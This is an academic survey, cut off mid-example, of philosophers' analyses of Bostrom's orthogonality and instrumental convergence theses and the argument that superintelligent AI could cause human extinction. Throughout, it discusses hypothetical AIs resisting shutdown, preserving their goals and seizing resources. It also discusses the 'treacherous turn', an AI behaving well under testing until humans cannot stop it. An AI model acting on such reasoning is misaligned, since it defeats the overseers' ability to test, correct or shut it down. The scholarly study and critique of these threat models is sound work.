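# Philosophers on the Orthogonality and Instrumental Convergence Theses

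## The two theses and the argument built on them

The orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because those things are useful for so many purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated both theses in a 2012 journal article. In a 2014 book, he combined them into an argument that the arrival of superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human beings in general intelligence) could well end in human extinction. Analytic philosophers have since examined how well the two theses support that argument.

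Both theses rest on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. For a student who takes a summer job to pay for a trip to Japan, the wages are an instrumental goal. The trip may be a final goal, or it may serve something further, such as pleasure.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent. His examples are AIs with a single, deliberately pointless final goal: counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maximiser has since become the standard example of an agent with an arbitrary and dangerous goal.

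Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A paperclip maximiser may be unreasonable, or even irrational in some richer sense, and still count as highly intelligent if it is good at getting paperclips. Some philosophers doubt that intelligence can be separated so fully from the question of what is worth wanting. Bostrom allows small exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

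The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and implies nothing about what is likely. For likelihood, Bostrom relies on a claim about engineering. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he points out that a programmer can easily write code to measure how many digits of pi a machine has stored, but would struggle to write code that measures human flourishing. He infers that the first superintelligence may end up with a simple and meaningless final goal unless its makers make a special effort to avoid this. That engineering claim could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

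### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom credits the idea behind his second thesis to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include tendencies for a system to improve itself, protect itself and its goals, and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own standard. It will resist, and it will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, although nobody gave it any goal beyond chess.

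Bostrom keeps the idea but avoids the word "drive" because he thinks it suggests a felt urge. He notes that we would not normally say people have a drive to file their tax returns, though people with all sorts of aims have reason to file them. He lists five convergent means, and the paperclip maximiser illustrates the reasoning behind each. It has reason to survive because it can make more paperclips if it still exists. It has reason to keep its present goal because a future self that cared about postage stamps would make stamps instead. Better cognition would improve its decisions, better technology would let it make more paperclips from the same wire, and it makes paperclips from resources such as matter and energy.

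Each goal on the list is useful only under certain conditions. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to keep any particular copy running. An agent may sometimes do best by changing its final goals, for instance so that partners can trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence takes resources to maintain, and Bostrom cites the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. New technology takes effort to develop and learn. Agents that cannot expand easily, or that have rivals of similar strength, may find that further resources are not worth the effort of acquiring them.

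Bostrom's boldest claim is that a "singleton", here a superintelligence with no serious rivals, would have reason to take resources from much of the universe once it could build self-replicating space probes. One successful launch would be enough to reach them, so even a slight benefit would justify the effort. A modest final goal doesn't provide an obvious stopping point either. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32, for as long as it had nothing better to do.

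### The argument to catastrophe

Bostrom never sets out his argument formally. John Danaher reconstructed it on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, identified further premises that lie between convergence and catastrophe. Put together, the argument runs:

1. The first superintelligent AI could gain an advantage over everyone else large enough to let it decide the future of the world.
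2. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it cared about human welfare, or about anything else in particular (orthogonality).
3. It is hard to give an AI system the goals that its designers intend, and hard to be confident before its release that they have succeeded (alignment difficulty).
4. So the first superintelligence could easily have a final goal that leaves human welfare out.
5. With almost any such goal, it would be likely to seek resources without limit and to remove threats to itself (instrumental convergence).
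6. Human beings consist of usable matter, depend on resources that the AI could put to other uses, and might try to interfere. If the AI succeeded, it would destroy or permanently disempower them.
7. So a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligent AI is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The argument needs both theses. Without orthogonality, a critic could reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is worth caring about and use the resources it acquired for good ends. Convergence lets Bostrom predict something about an agent's conduct while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. Otherwise, the machine's goals could be very strange and still do no harm; an AI that wanted only the digits of pi might calculate them in its data centre without seeking more resources. But the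 two theses do not establish the conclusion by themselves, because a weak AI might want all the resources on Earth and fail to get any, and a powerful one would be no threat if its makers could reliably give it goals that people can live with.

An obvious response to alignment difficulty is to test the system before releasing it. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would see that it can better achieve its goals by behaving well until humans can no longer stop it. He calls the moment when it changes course the "treacherous turn". Danaher objects that if friendly and unfriendly systems would both pass the tests, no number of good results could rule out the danger, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. He suspects that Bostrom would give some weight to a large body of reassuring evidence, but could not find him saying so in the chapter.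 Bostrom's reply also relies on instrumental convergence a second time, since it assumes that behaving well under test is useful whatever the AI's final goals are. Anyone who doubts the convergence thesis therefore has some reason to doubt this defence of alignment difficulty too.

Tarsney distinguishes three ways an AI that seeks power could cause a catastrophe. Humanity's loss of power might itself be the catastrophe. The AI might use its power to achieve a ruinous final goal, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or its best way of getting power might be to kill or enslave the people who could threaten it. Someone could accept one of these and reject the others.

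Bostrom hedges a good deal. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," he writes in the preface. In the chapter that contains the argument, he claims to see only its "outlines" and concedes "loose ends", in particular whether the people who build a superintelligence could keep it from gaining a decisive advantage or could shape its values. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow quotes him as concluding that catastrophe is "the default outcome", which is stronger than "a plausible default outcome". Gallow also notes that Bostrom claims less than the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances is that everyone dies. A stronger conclusion needs more support from the premises, so an objection could defeat Yudkowsky's conclusion without defeating Bostrom's.

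### From what would help to what an agent would do

Bostrom's official statement of instrumental convergence contains an inference. He first claims that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, and then, after the word "implying", that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the two claims separate names:

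- Goal Realization: having certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, and this holds for many different goals in many different situations.
- Goal Pursuit: intelligent agents of many different kinds would be likely to seek those things.

Gallow makes almost the same distinction, except that his version of Goal Pursuit concerns what it would be rational for an agent to pursue. Both deny that Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization. Gallow uses himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and because he might fail.

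Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, makes this point precise. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, that represents how much an agent values that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

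Suppose that a paperclip maximiser's utility is the number of crates of paperclips it makes this year. It can run its small factory and make 100 crates for certain. Or it can spend part of the year trying to get hold of a larger factory. If it succeeds it will make 1,000 crates, and if it fails it will have time for only 40. With a 5 percent chance of success, the expected utility of trying is

0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 40 = 50 + 38 = 88,

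which is less than 100. So an agent that cares about nothing except paperclips, and would make ten times as many with the larger factory, should not try to get it. With a 10 percent chance of success the sum comes to 100 + 36 = 136, and it should. The larger factory would be equally useful in both cases, so Goal Realization cannot settle which choice the agent will make.

Omohundro argues that an AI would choose in this way because any agent that doesn't is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standard. An AI that could rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind. But he, like Gallow, adopts expected utility as the usual assumption about instrumental rationality,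 so any disagreement either has with Bostrom is about something else.

A natural defence of Bostrom's inference is that superintelligent agents could acquire wealth or technology at far lower cost than Gallow could, and so would be more willing to do it. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to discourage. This seems right about costs, but it does not address the chance of success. A more capable agent would presumably fail less often, and in the factory example a rise in the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent was enough to reverse the decision. Gallow and Tarsney have both tried to calculate how far such considerations favour the same choices across all possible goals.

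Thorstad points out that even Goal Pursuit is too weak for the argument to catastrophe, because it leaves open how much of anything the agents would pursue. Most people pursue money by working for it. Few rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. The argument needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Bostrom tries to establish this with his examples of the space probes and the 32 paperclips, which give a reason to think that a little more would always help. But whether an agent would act for so small a benefit depends on what else it values, and an agent that put even moderate weight on human lives might decline.

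Four philosophers have done much of the work of testing these steps. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, October 2024) examines what it is for an action to promote a goal, and so to give an agent with that goal a reason to perform the action. It concludes that neither of two existing accounts of promotion supports a dangerous form of convergence. Gallow, in the same journal, supposes that an agent's goals are random and concludes that the resulting biases in its choices support Bostrom's fear weakly at best. Tarsney, in a paper circulated in June 2025, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that this idea may predict little about agents with no real prospect of near-absolute power. Thorstad, in a June 2026 paper, concludes that the leading arguments for Catastrophic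 Goal Pursuit, both informal and mathematical, fail to establish it.

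## What intelligence and instrumental reason demand

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not require an agent to have any particular final goals. The convergence thesis relies on the idea that instrumental reason does require certain things of nearly every agent, whatever its final goals. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that an agent intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be able to see that its goals were bad. Others object to the convergence thesis, arguing that instrumental reason demands less than Bostrom supposes, either about acquiring resources or about keeping one's present goals.

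### Intelligence and final goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who predict superintelligence mean general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a higher level. People who defend orthogonality mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching whatever goal one has. An argument whose key word changes meaning between premises is invalid, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in both premises.

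They find orthogonality doubtful if both premises concern general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, then revise them and act differently. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeded ours in virtually every domain should also be able to revise its goals.

If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, orthogonality holds, but Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero is far better than any human at chess and Go and threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's chess machine becomes a threat only when it starts to think about its power supply and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep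 working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They think a machine that can widen its view as the general does has general intelligence. They find it arbitrary that, in the risk argument, a superintelligent Go program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but apparently can't conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

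The obvious reply is to use Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, in both premises. Bostrom does not always keep to this definition. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an online essay, finds three different conceptions of intelligence in his book, including the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. But the narrow definition seems to be enough for the argument. The imagined AI is dangerous because it can predict what people will do and plan around them. The line between the two kinds of thought is not arbitrary either. A good planner looks for any fact that affects whether it will win, including the fact that someone could switch it off, but the thought that some things matter more than winning would not help it win.

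Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a fuller version of this reply. He distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that we can, including the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But a more intelligent agent is also less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is green cheese. Häggström argues that to an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the thought is false. If the term instead means more suffering, or more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still not care.

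Häggström admits that this reply could fail if there are objective moral truths. For these truths to protect us, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn them, and learning them would have to make it act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out, and he concedes that his own case is somewhat circular because it assumes that an AI can have stable final goals. Even if all three conditions held, humanity might not survive. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, an AI that obeyed it might replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

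Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI could know what was right and feel no motivation to do it. They reply that this claim would need its own defence, and that anyone who could supply one would no longer need orthogonality. Bostrom can draw support here from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate, although he says his thesis does not depend on it.

A later defence, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that two minds with the same information will tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, because reality provides a single standard for scoring predictions. "Steering", or bringing about the outcomes one wants, has no such standard, so two excellent planners may pursue quite different outcomes. A moral realist could answer that there is a correct outcome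 to pursue too. This defence therefore depends, like Häggström's, on whether a moral truth would move an agent that did not already care about morality. As evidence that it might, Müller and Cannon point out that reflection sometimes moves human beings. But a person who gives up a goal on reflection usually has other concerns to appeal to, and an agent with a single final goal would have none.

So the charge that the argument is invalid seems to fail, but this defense of orthogonality shows only that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes advocates for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with suggesting an intermediate view, in which an AI that revised its goals might end up with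 any goal from a limited set. That set would be larger than the single goal a moral realist might expect, but much smaller than the set of all possible goals. The AI's designers would then need to give it a starting goal close to a good one in the set.

### Reasons to acquire extreme resources

Sharadin grants that an agent could have any goals at all and asks what it would then have reason to do. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows:

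1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

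The argument is valid, and almost every philosopher accepts something like the first premise. The second is plausible because resources such as energy are widely useful, and an agent with more than it needs can trade the surplus for something else. But Sharadin thinks a conclusion this alarming should not rest on intuition, and that we need to know what it is to promote a goal in order to assess the second premise.

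The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but philosophers have had trouble agreeing on what to compare the action with. One proposal compares it with doing nothing. Sharadin's counterexample is an academic, Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he follows up on his application. Doing nothing is the only way for Artie to promote his goal, but the proposal implies that it doesn't, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

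Another proposal compares performing the action with not performing it. Suppose now that Artie is certain to get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and that he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head doesn't promote his goal on this proposal, even though it guarantees him the job, because he would have got the job anyway.

A third proposal compares the probability of success just after the action with the probability just before it. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He has three options:

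| Artie's plan | Probability that he adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

If Artie decides to publish sporadically, his probability of getting tenure falls to 0.75, so on this proposal, publishing sporadically works against his goal. Sharadin calls this absurd. Artie has some reason to publish sporadically, even though it isn't his best plan, because it gives him a good chance of tenure and never publishing gives him almost none. Deciding to publish sporadically lowers the probability only because he was already likely to do something better.

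Sharadin's solution, which he first proposed with Finnur Dellsén in 2019, is to compare actions with each other instead of with a single baseline. Doing X *rather than* Y promotes a goal if and only if the goal is more likely given X than given Y. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes Artie's goal, because 0.75 is greater than 0.001, but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not, because 0.75 is less than 0.95. Comparing actions this way also solves the two puzzles about the job at Princeton.

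Reasons then become comparative too, and a reason that sounds frightening may be harmless once we state the comparison. For almost any goal Brett might have, he is more likely to achieve it by cooking and eating people than by eating poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this gives us no reason to avoid him unless he is likely to have only those two options.

Sharadin argues that Bostrom faces a dilemma of this kind. Acting to acquire extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal. But a reason to prefer extreme resources to none is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two, and few agents will. Sharadin remarks that we could prevent such situations by giving every agent, including artificial ones, a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous in many situations, but Sharadin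 thinks that many goals give an agent no such reason. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, he is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. And someone whose goal is to belong to the middle class would be less likely to achieve it with extreme resources.

Bostrom's own examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that Bostrom would need to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals, which he can't do while claiming to assume nothing about what they want. Sharadin also distinguishes *having* extreme resources from *pursuing* them, much as Gallow and Thorstad do. He argues that even for an agent with an open-ended goal, pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in more disastrous ways.

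The theory of promotion matters less here than it may appear to. Anyone who uses expected utility already compares each action with the alternatives, and would ask whether pursuing extreme resources was better than settling for moderate ones. The claim that, for many goals, extreme resources are not the better choice damages Bostrom's argument, and that claim depends a good deal on cases like the stick of gum.

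Sharadin also considers a "fit-based" account of promotion, which doesn't involve probability. On this account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the way the goal represents it. A world in which someone has counted 99 percent of the grains of sand on a beach fits the goal of counting them all better than a world in which she has counted half. One attraction of the account is that it explains how someone can promote an impossible goal. Nobody can achieve the goal of achieving nothing, since success would itself be an achievement, but someone who wrecks her other projects seems to get closer to it.

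This account supports Bostrom's claim even less. If an agent wants to count the sand, owning more of the solar system does not bring the world any closer to one in which it has done so. If Sharadin has $1 million and wants gum, an extra dollar does not improve the fit between the world and his goal. Extreme resources improve the fit only if they are part of the agent's goal or, Sharadin allows, a necessary means to it.

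Taken alone, however, the fit-based account seems to exclude too much. Suppose a student could pay for a trip to Japan either by working or by borrowing. A summer job would make the trip more likely, so she has an instrumental reason to take one, even though a world where she is at home with money in the bank is not much like one where she is in Japan. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account typically combine it with a probabilistic one for this sort of reason. Adding the probabilistic account brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

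### Finite goals and endless checking

Bostrom's example of an AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips suggests a reply to examples like the stick of gum. In his book, Bostrom makes the same point about an AI whose only goal is to make one million paperclips. A reasonable AI would never be completely certain it had succeeded, so counting again would have higher expected utility than stopping. He makes exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation and for one whose final goal penalises excessively wide effects on the world.

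This is a good reply to the claim that $1 million would make no difference to someone who wants gum. The shop might have raised its prices, or the buyer might drop the dollar on the way, and on Sharadin's own definition any increase in probability counts. But in the example he also wants the gum *right now*, and the delay from acquiring $1 million would hurt him far more than the extra money would help. The endless checker must likewise acquire resources before it can use them, and Bostrom's reply works only if the extra certainty is worth more than what the checker gives up to acquire them.

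That certainty may be worth very little. Suppose the AI wants a million paperclips to exist at the end of the year and, after many recounts, puts the chance of a shortfall at one in a billion. Better checks could improve its chance of success by at most one in a billion. If trying to take over the world's factories carried even a one in a million risk of provoking someone to destroy the paperclips, the attempt would reduce its overall chance of success. An agent that cared only about those paperclips should therefore not try to take over the factories.

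The calculation changes if the goal is to *have made* a million paperclips at any time. Destroying the paperclips afterwards cannot undo that achievement. If the AI has already succeeded, it loses nothing by trying to take over the world, and if it has unknowingly failed, more resources might help it find out. Even then, it must compare a takeover with quietly recounting on the equipment it already has. If a takeover is likely to fail and get the AI shut down, attempting one would reduce its chance of correcting a mistake. Bostrom's reply is most convincing for an agent that has no other goals, faces no deadline, and is almost certain to win any conflict. The last condition is close to the first premise of the argument to catastrophe, that the AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

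The reply also doesn't establish how strong the reason is. Sharadin says that reasons to acquire extreme resources are likely to be very weak even if they exist. A reason to remove a one in a billion chance of error is about as weak as a reason can be, and an agent with almost any other concern would have a stronger reason to spend its time on that other concern.

### Keeping one's goals

Goal preservation has often seemed the most secure item on Bostrom's list, since a paperclip maximiser that came to care about something else would make fewer paperclips. Häggström adds that reflection would not change the maximiser's goal. If it wondered whether it would be better to care about preserving ecosystems, it would need a standard for "better", and its only standard is the number of paperclips.

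There are exceptions to goal preservation, but they fit the same reasoning. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. In return, the more powerful AI will create and maintain 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will produce the most paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss other strategic situations in which a superintelligent AI would do the same.

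Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object to the reasoning behind the instrumental convergence thesis. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Bostrom wants to make predictions about agents with any ends, so he can appeal only to means-rationality. But means-rationality, they argue, does not forbid an agent to drop a goal. While the agent has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it. Once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has that end, so it can't fail to take the means to it. The agent therefore never violates means-rationality by dropping the goal.

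*In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) describes a familiar problem about instrumental reason. If people have reason to take the necessary means to whatever they intend, it seems they can give themselves a reason to do something just by forming an intention, however they came to form it. "Wide-scope" theorists avoid this by holding that rationality requires an agent either to take the means or to give up the end, so an agent who gives up the end fully complies.

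When Southan presented the paper online, several readers replied that the mistake occurs earlier, when the agent decides to let the goal go. In one critic's example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will never be blue. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she must keep the goal to get one. She therefore fails to take a necessary means to an end she has at that moment.

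The authors anticipate this argument, which they call the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it fails to achieve it. The critic answered that irrationality consists in neglecting the necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it, since a perfectly rational agent can fail through bad luck. According to the critic, Marian neglects the necessary means on the first day, so she is irrational then, whatever she wants on the second.

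Other readers put the objection in terms of utility. Suppose Marian assigns a utility of 1 to the wall ending up blue and 0 to any other outcome. If keeping her goal guarantees that she will finish the job, pressing the button has an expected utility of 1 and not pressing it has an expected utility of 0. Her utilities depend on the wall, not on what she will want tomorrow. These readers suspected that the authors had in mind a short-sighted agent that ignores the future, or one that judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. An agent of the second kind would have a reason to adopt very easy goals.

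Southan denied assuming either. An agent might use its present goal to evaluate the future and still regard failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has the goal. Some human desires work this way, since someone who wants dessert need not mind losing her appetite before it arrives. But many do not. A parent who wants her children to be safe would usually refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them. An agent with a goal like the parent's has an instrumental reason to preserve it, and the timing problem does not seem to remove that reason.

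One reader went further and argued that an agent indifferent to whether its goal is ever achieved does not really have a goal, just as an employee with no desire to finish a report does not really have that goal. Southan agreed that this needed more explanation and was already working on a paper about it. In reply to other readers, Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and warned against assuming that a superintelligence would care about things the way people do.

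The conclusion is also weaker than it may appear. It is only that dropping a goal is not *irrational*. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually rational. Bostrom could accept this and still predict that most intelligent agents will tend to keep their goals, if such agents tend to do what makes success more likely. Gallow, who is generally sceptical about convergence, also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires.

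Another reader suggested that AI systems will probably have self-preserving goals anyway, because humans do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a different argument from Bostrom and Omohundro's. It relies on a view about what AI systems will be like, whereas they wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a mind unlike any we know.

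## What an agent with random goals would choose

Gallow and Tarsney both test the convergence thesis on an agent whose final goals are unknown. They suppose its goals come from a probability distribution that favours no outcome over another, and it then maximises expected utility. If most such agents would protect themselves or acquire resources, something like instrumental convergence is true. The two philosophers reach different conclusions.

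### Three biases

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving a number to each "world", meaning each complete way that history might go. The number is higher the better that world satisfies the agent. He calls desires random if they meet three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
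- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes any others.

Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each over the other. Bostrom can accept this, since he claims only that convergence is likely.

In any one-off decision, random desires are as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. Any set of desires can be inverted, so that a world some distance above the average is now the same distance below it. The inverted desires are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse every preference between acts. So an agent with random desires, offered a single choice between certain survival and a one in six chance of death, is as likely to take the gamble as to refuse it.

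With three or more acts, even odds between each pair do not make every act equally likely to come out best. Suppose that act A has one certain outcome, while acts B and C each lead to one of four outcomes with equal probability. All nine outcomes are different, and their values come independently from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected utility of B is an average of four values, so high ones and low ones tend to cancel out. In general, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities:

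A: √(1²) = 1

B and C: √(4 × (1/4)²) = 1/2

A's expected utility varies twice as widely as B's or C's, so A is the best of the three about 40 percent of the time and the worst about 40 percent of the time. B and C are each the best about 30 percent of the time. Gallow proves that, when desires are normally distributed, an agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

He doubts that this bias helps Bostrom. The results of new technology or improved cognition are hard to foresee, so the bias may count against pursuing them. A world without people might be more predictable than ours, but the result of trying to exterminate people would be hard to predict, because it would depend on how they responded.

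An agent with random goals is also biased towards keeping its desires. In Gallow's simple case, an agent will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. It can reach three outcomes: *a* with changed desires, *a* with the original desires, and *b* with the original desires. If the values of these outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Two of the three require it to keep its desires, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. The timing problem does not affect this result, because the result concerns what agents are likely to do, not whether doing otherwise would be irrational.

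The last bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days. The agent can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait, but it must take a prize by the fifth day. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the first prize with probability 1/5 and waits with probability 4/5. Gallow finds this bias both in "resolute" agents, which pick a plan at the start and stick to it, and in "sophisticated" ones, which predict what they will want to do later and choose accordingly.

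Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to distinguish this from a bias towards staying alive. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play and run a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With only one round, the agent is equally likely to play or take the safe option. Further rounds add plans that begin with playing but none that begin with the safe option. If the agent can play at most twice and its desires are normally distributed, it plays in the first round about 64 percent of the time.

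The game is unusual because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing more to decide. Staying alive normally leaves an agent more choices than dying, and in those cases the bias would favour survival.

All three biases may be slight, because Gallow uses "bias" towards an act to mean only that its probability is greater than 1/*n* when there are *n* acts to choose from. He points out that people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to pick either. He also proves that an agent with random desires chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2^(*n*−1), so no act is ever certain to be chosen. With three acts, for example, each has at least a 25 percent chance.

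### Power as a wider range of prospects

Tarsney asks about power because he thinks most or all of the proposed convergent goals are forms of it. His conditions on random goals differ from Gallow's. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change the probability of an assignment of utilities. The distribution must not rule out any assignment. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals. He does not assume that utilities are independent or that high ones are as likely as low ones.

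A "lottery", in decision theory, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and considers four ways of making "wider" precise:

| Notion of power | Position 1 confers more power than position 2 if | What a random agent does when offered both |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery that position 2 offers, and others too | More likely than not to choose position 1 |
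| Interiority | it also lets the agent adjust each of position 2's lotteries slightly in any direction | Almost certain to choose position 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | the inclusion test holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose position 1 as position 2 |
| Permuted interiority | the interiority test holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely than not to choose position 1 |

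Imagine two drinks machines, one offering tea and coffee and the other offering tea, coffee and cocoa. The second confers more power in the inclusion sense. An agent that likes cocoa best will choose it. An agent that prefers tea or coffee has no reason to favour either machine, and Tarsney assumes that such agents choose at random. If no two drinks tie, the probability of choosing the second machine is

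1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

The general proof has the same two parts. The more powerful position is never worse, because everything the other position offers is still available. To show that it is sometimes better, Tarsney picks a lottery that only the more powerful position offers. Because an agent can randomise between strategies, the set of lotteries available from the weaker position is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For any lottery outside such a set, some assignment of utilities ranks it above everything inside. The lottery still ranks highest after small changes to those utilities. Since the distribution rules nothing out, these assignments together have positive probability.

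Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose one machine dispenses tea, coffee or cocoa at random, with equal chances, and another lets the agent choose. Any agent that is not indifferent between all three will choose the second machine, whichever drinks it prefers, because it can swap some chance of a worse drink for a better one. It will also accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

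Relabelling makes it possible to compare positions that offer different things. Suppose that one option gives a 1/2 chance of tea, 1/3 of coffee and 1/6 of cocoa. Another lets the agent pick between two lotteries:

- 1/3 tea, 1/2 coffee, 1/6 cocoa
- 1/6 tea, 2/3 coffee, 1/6 cocoa

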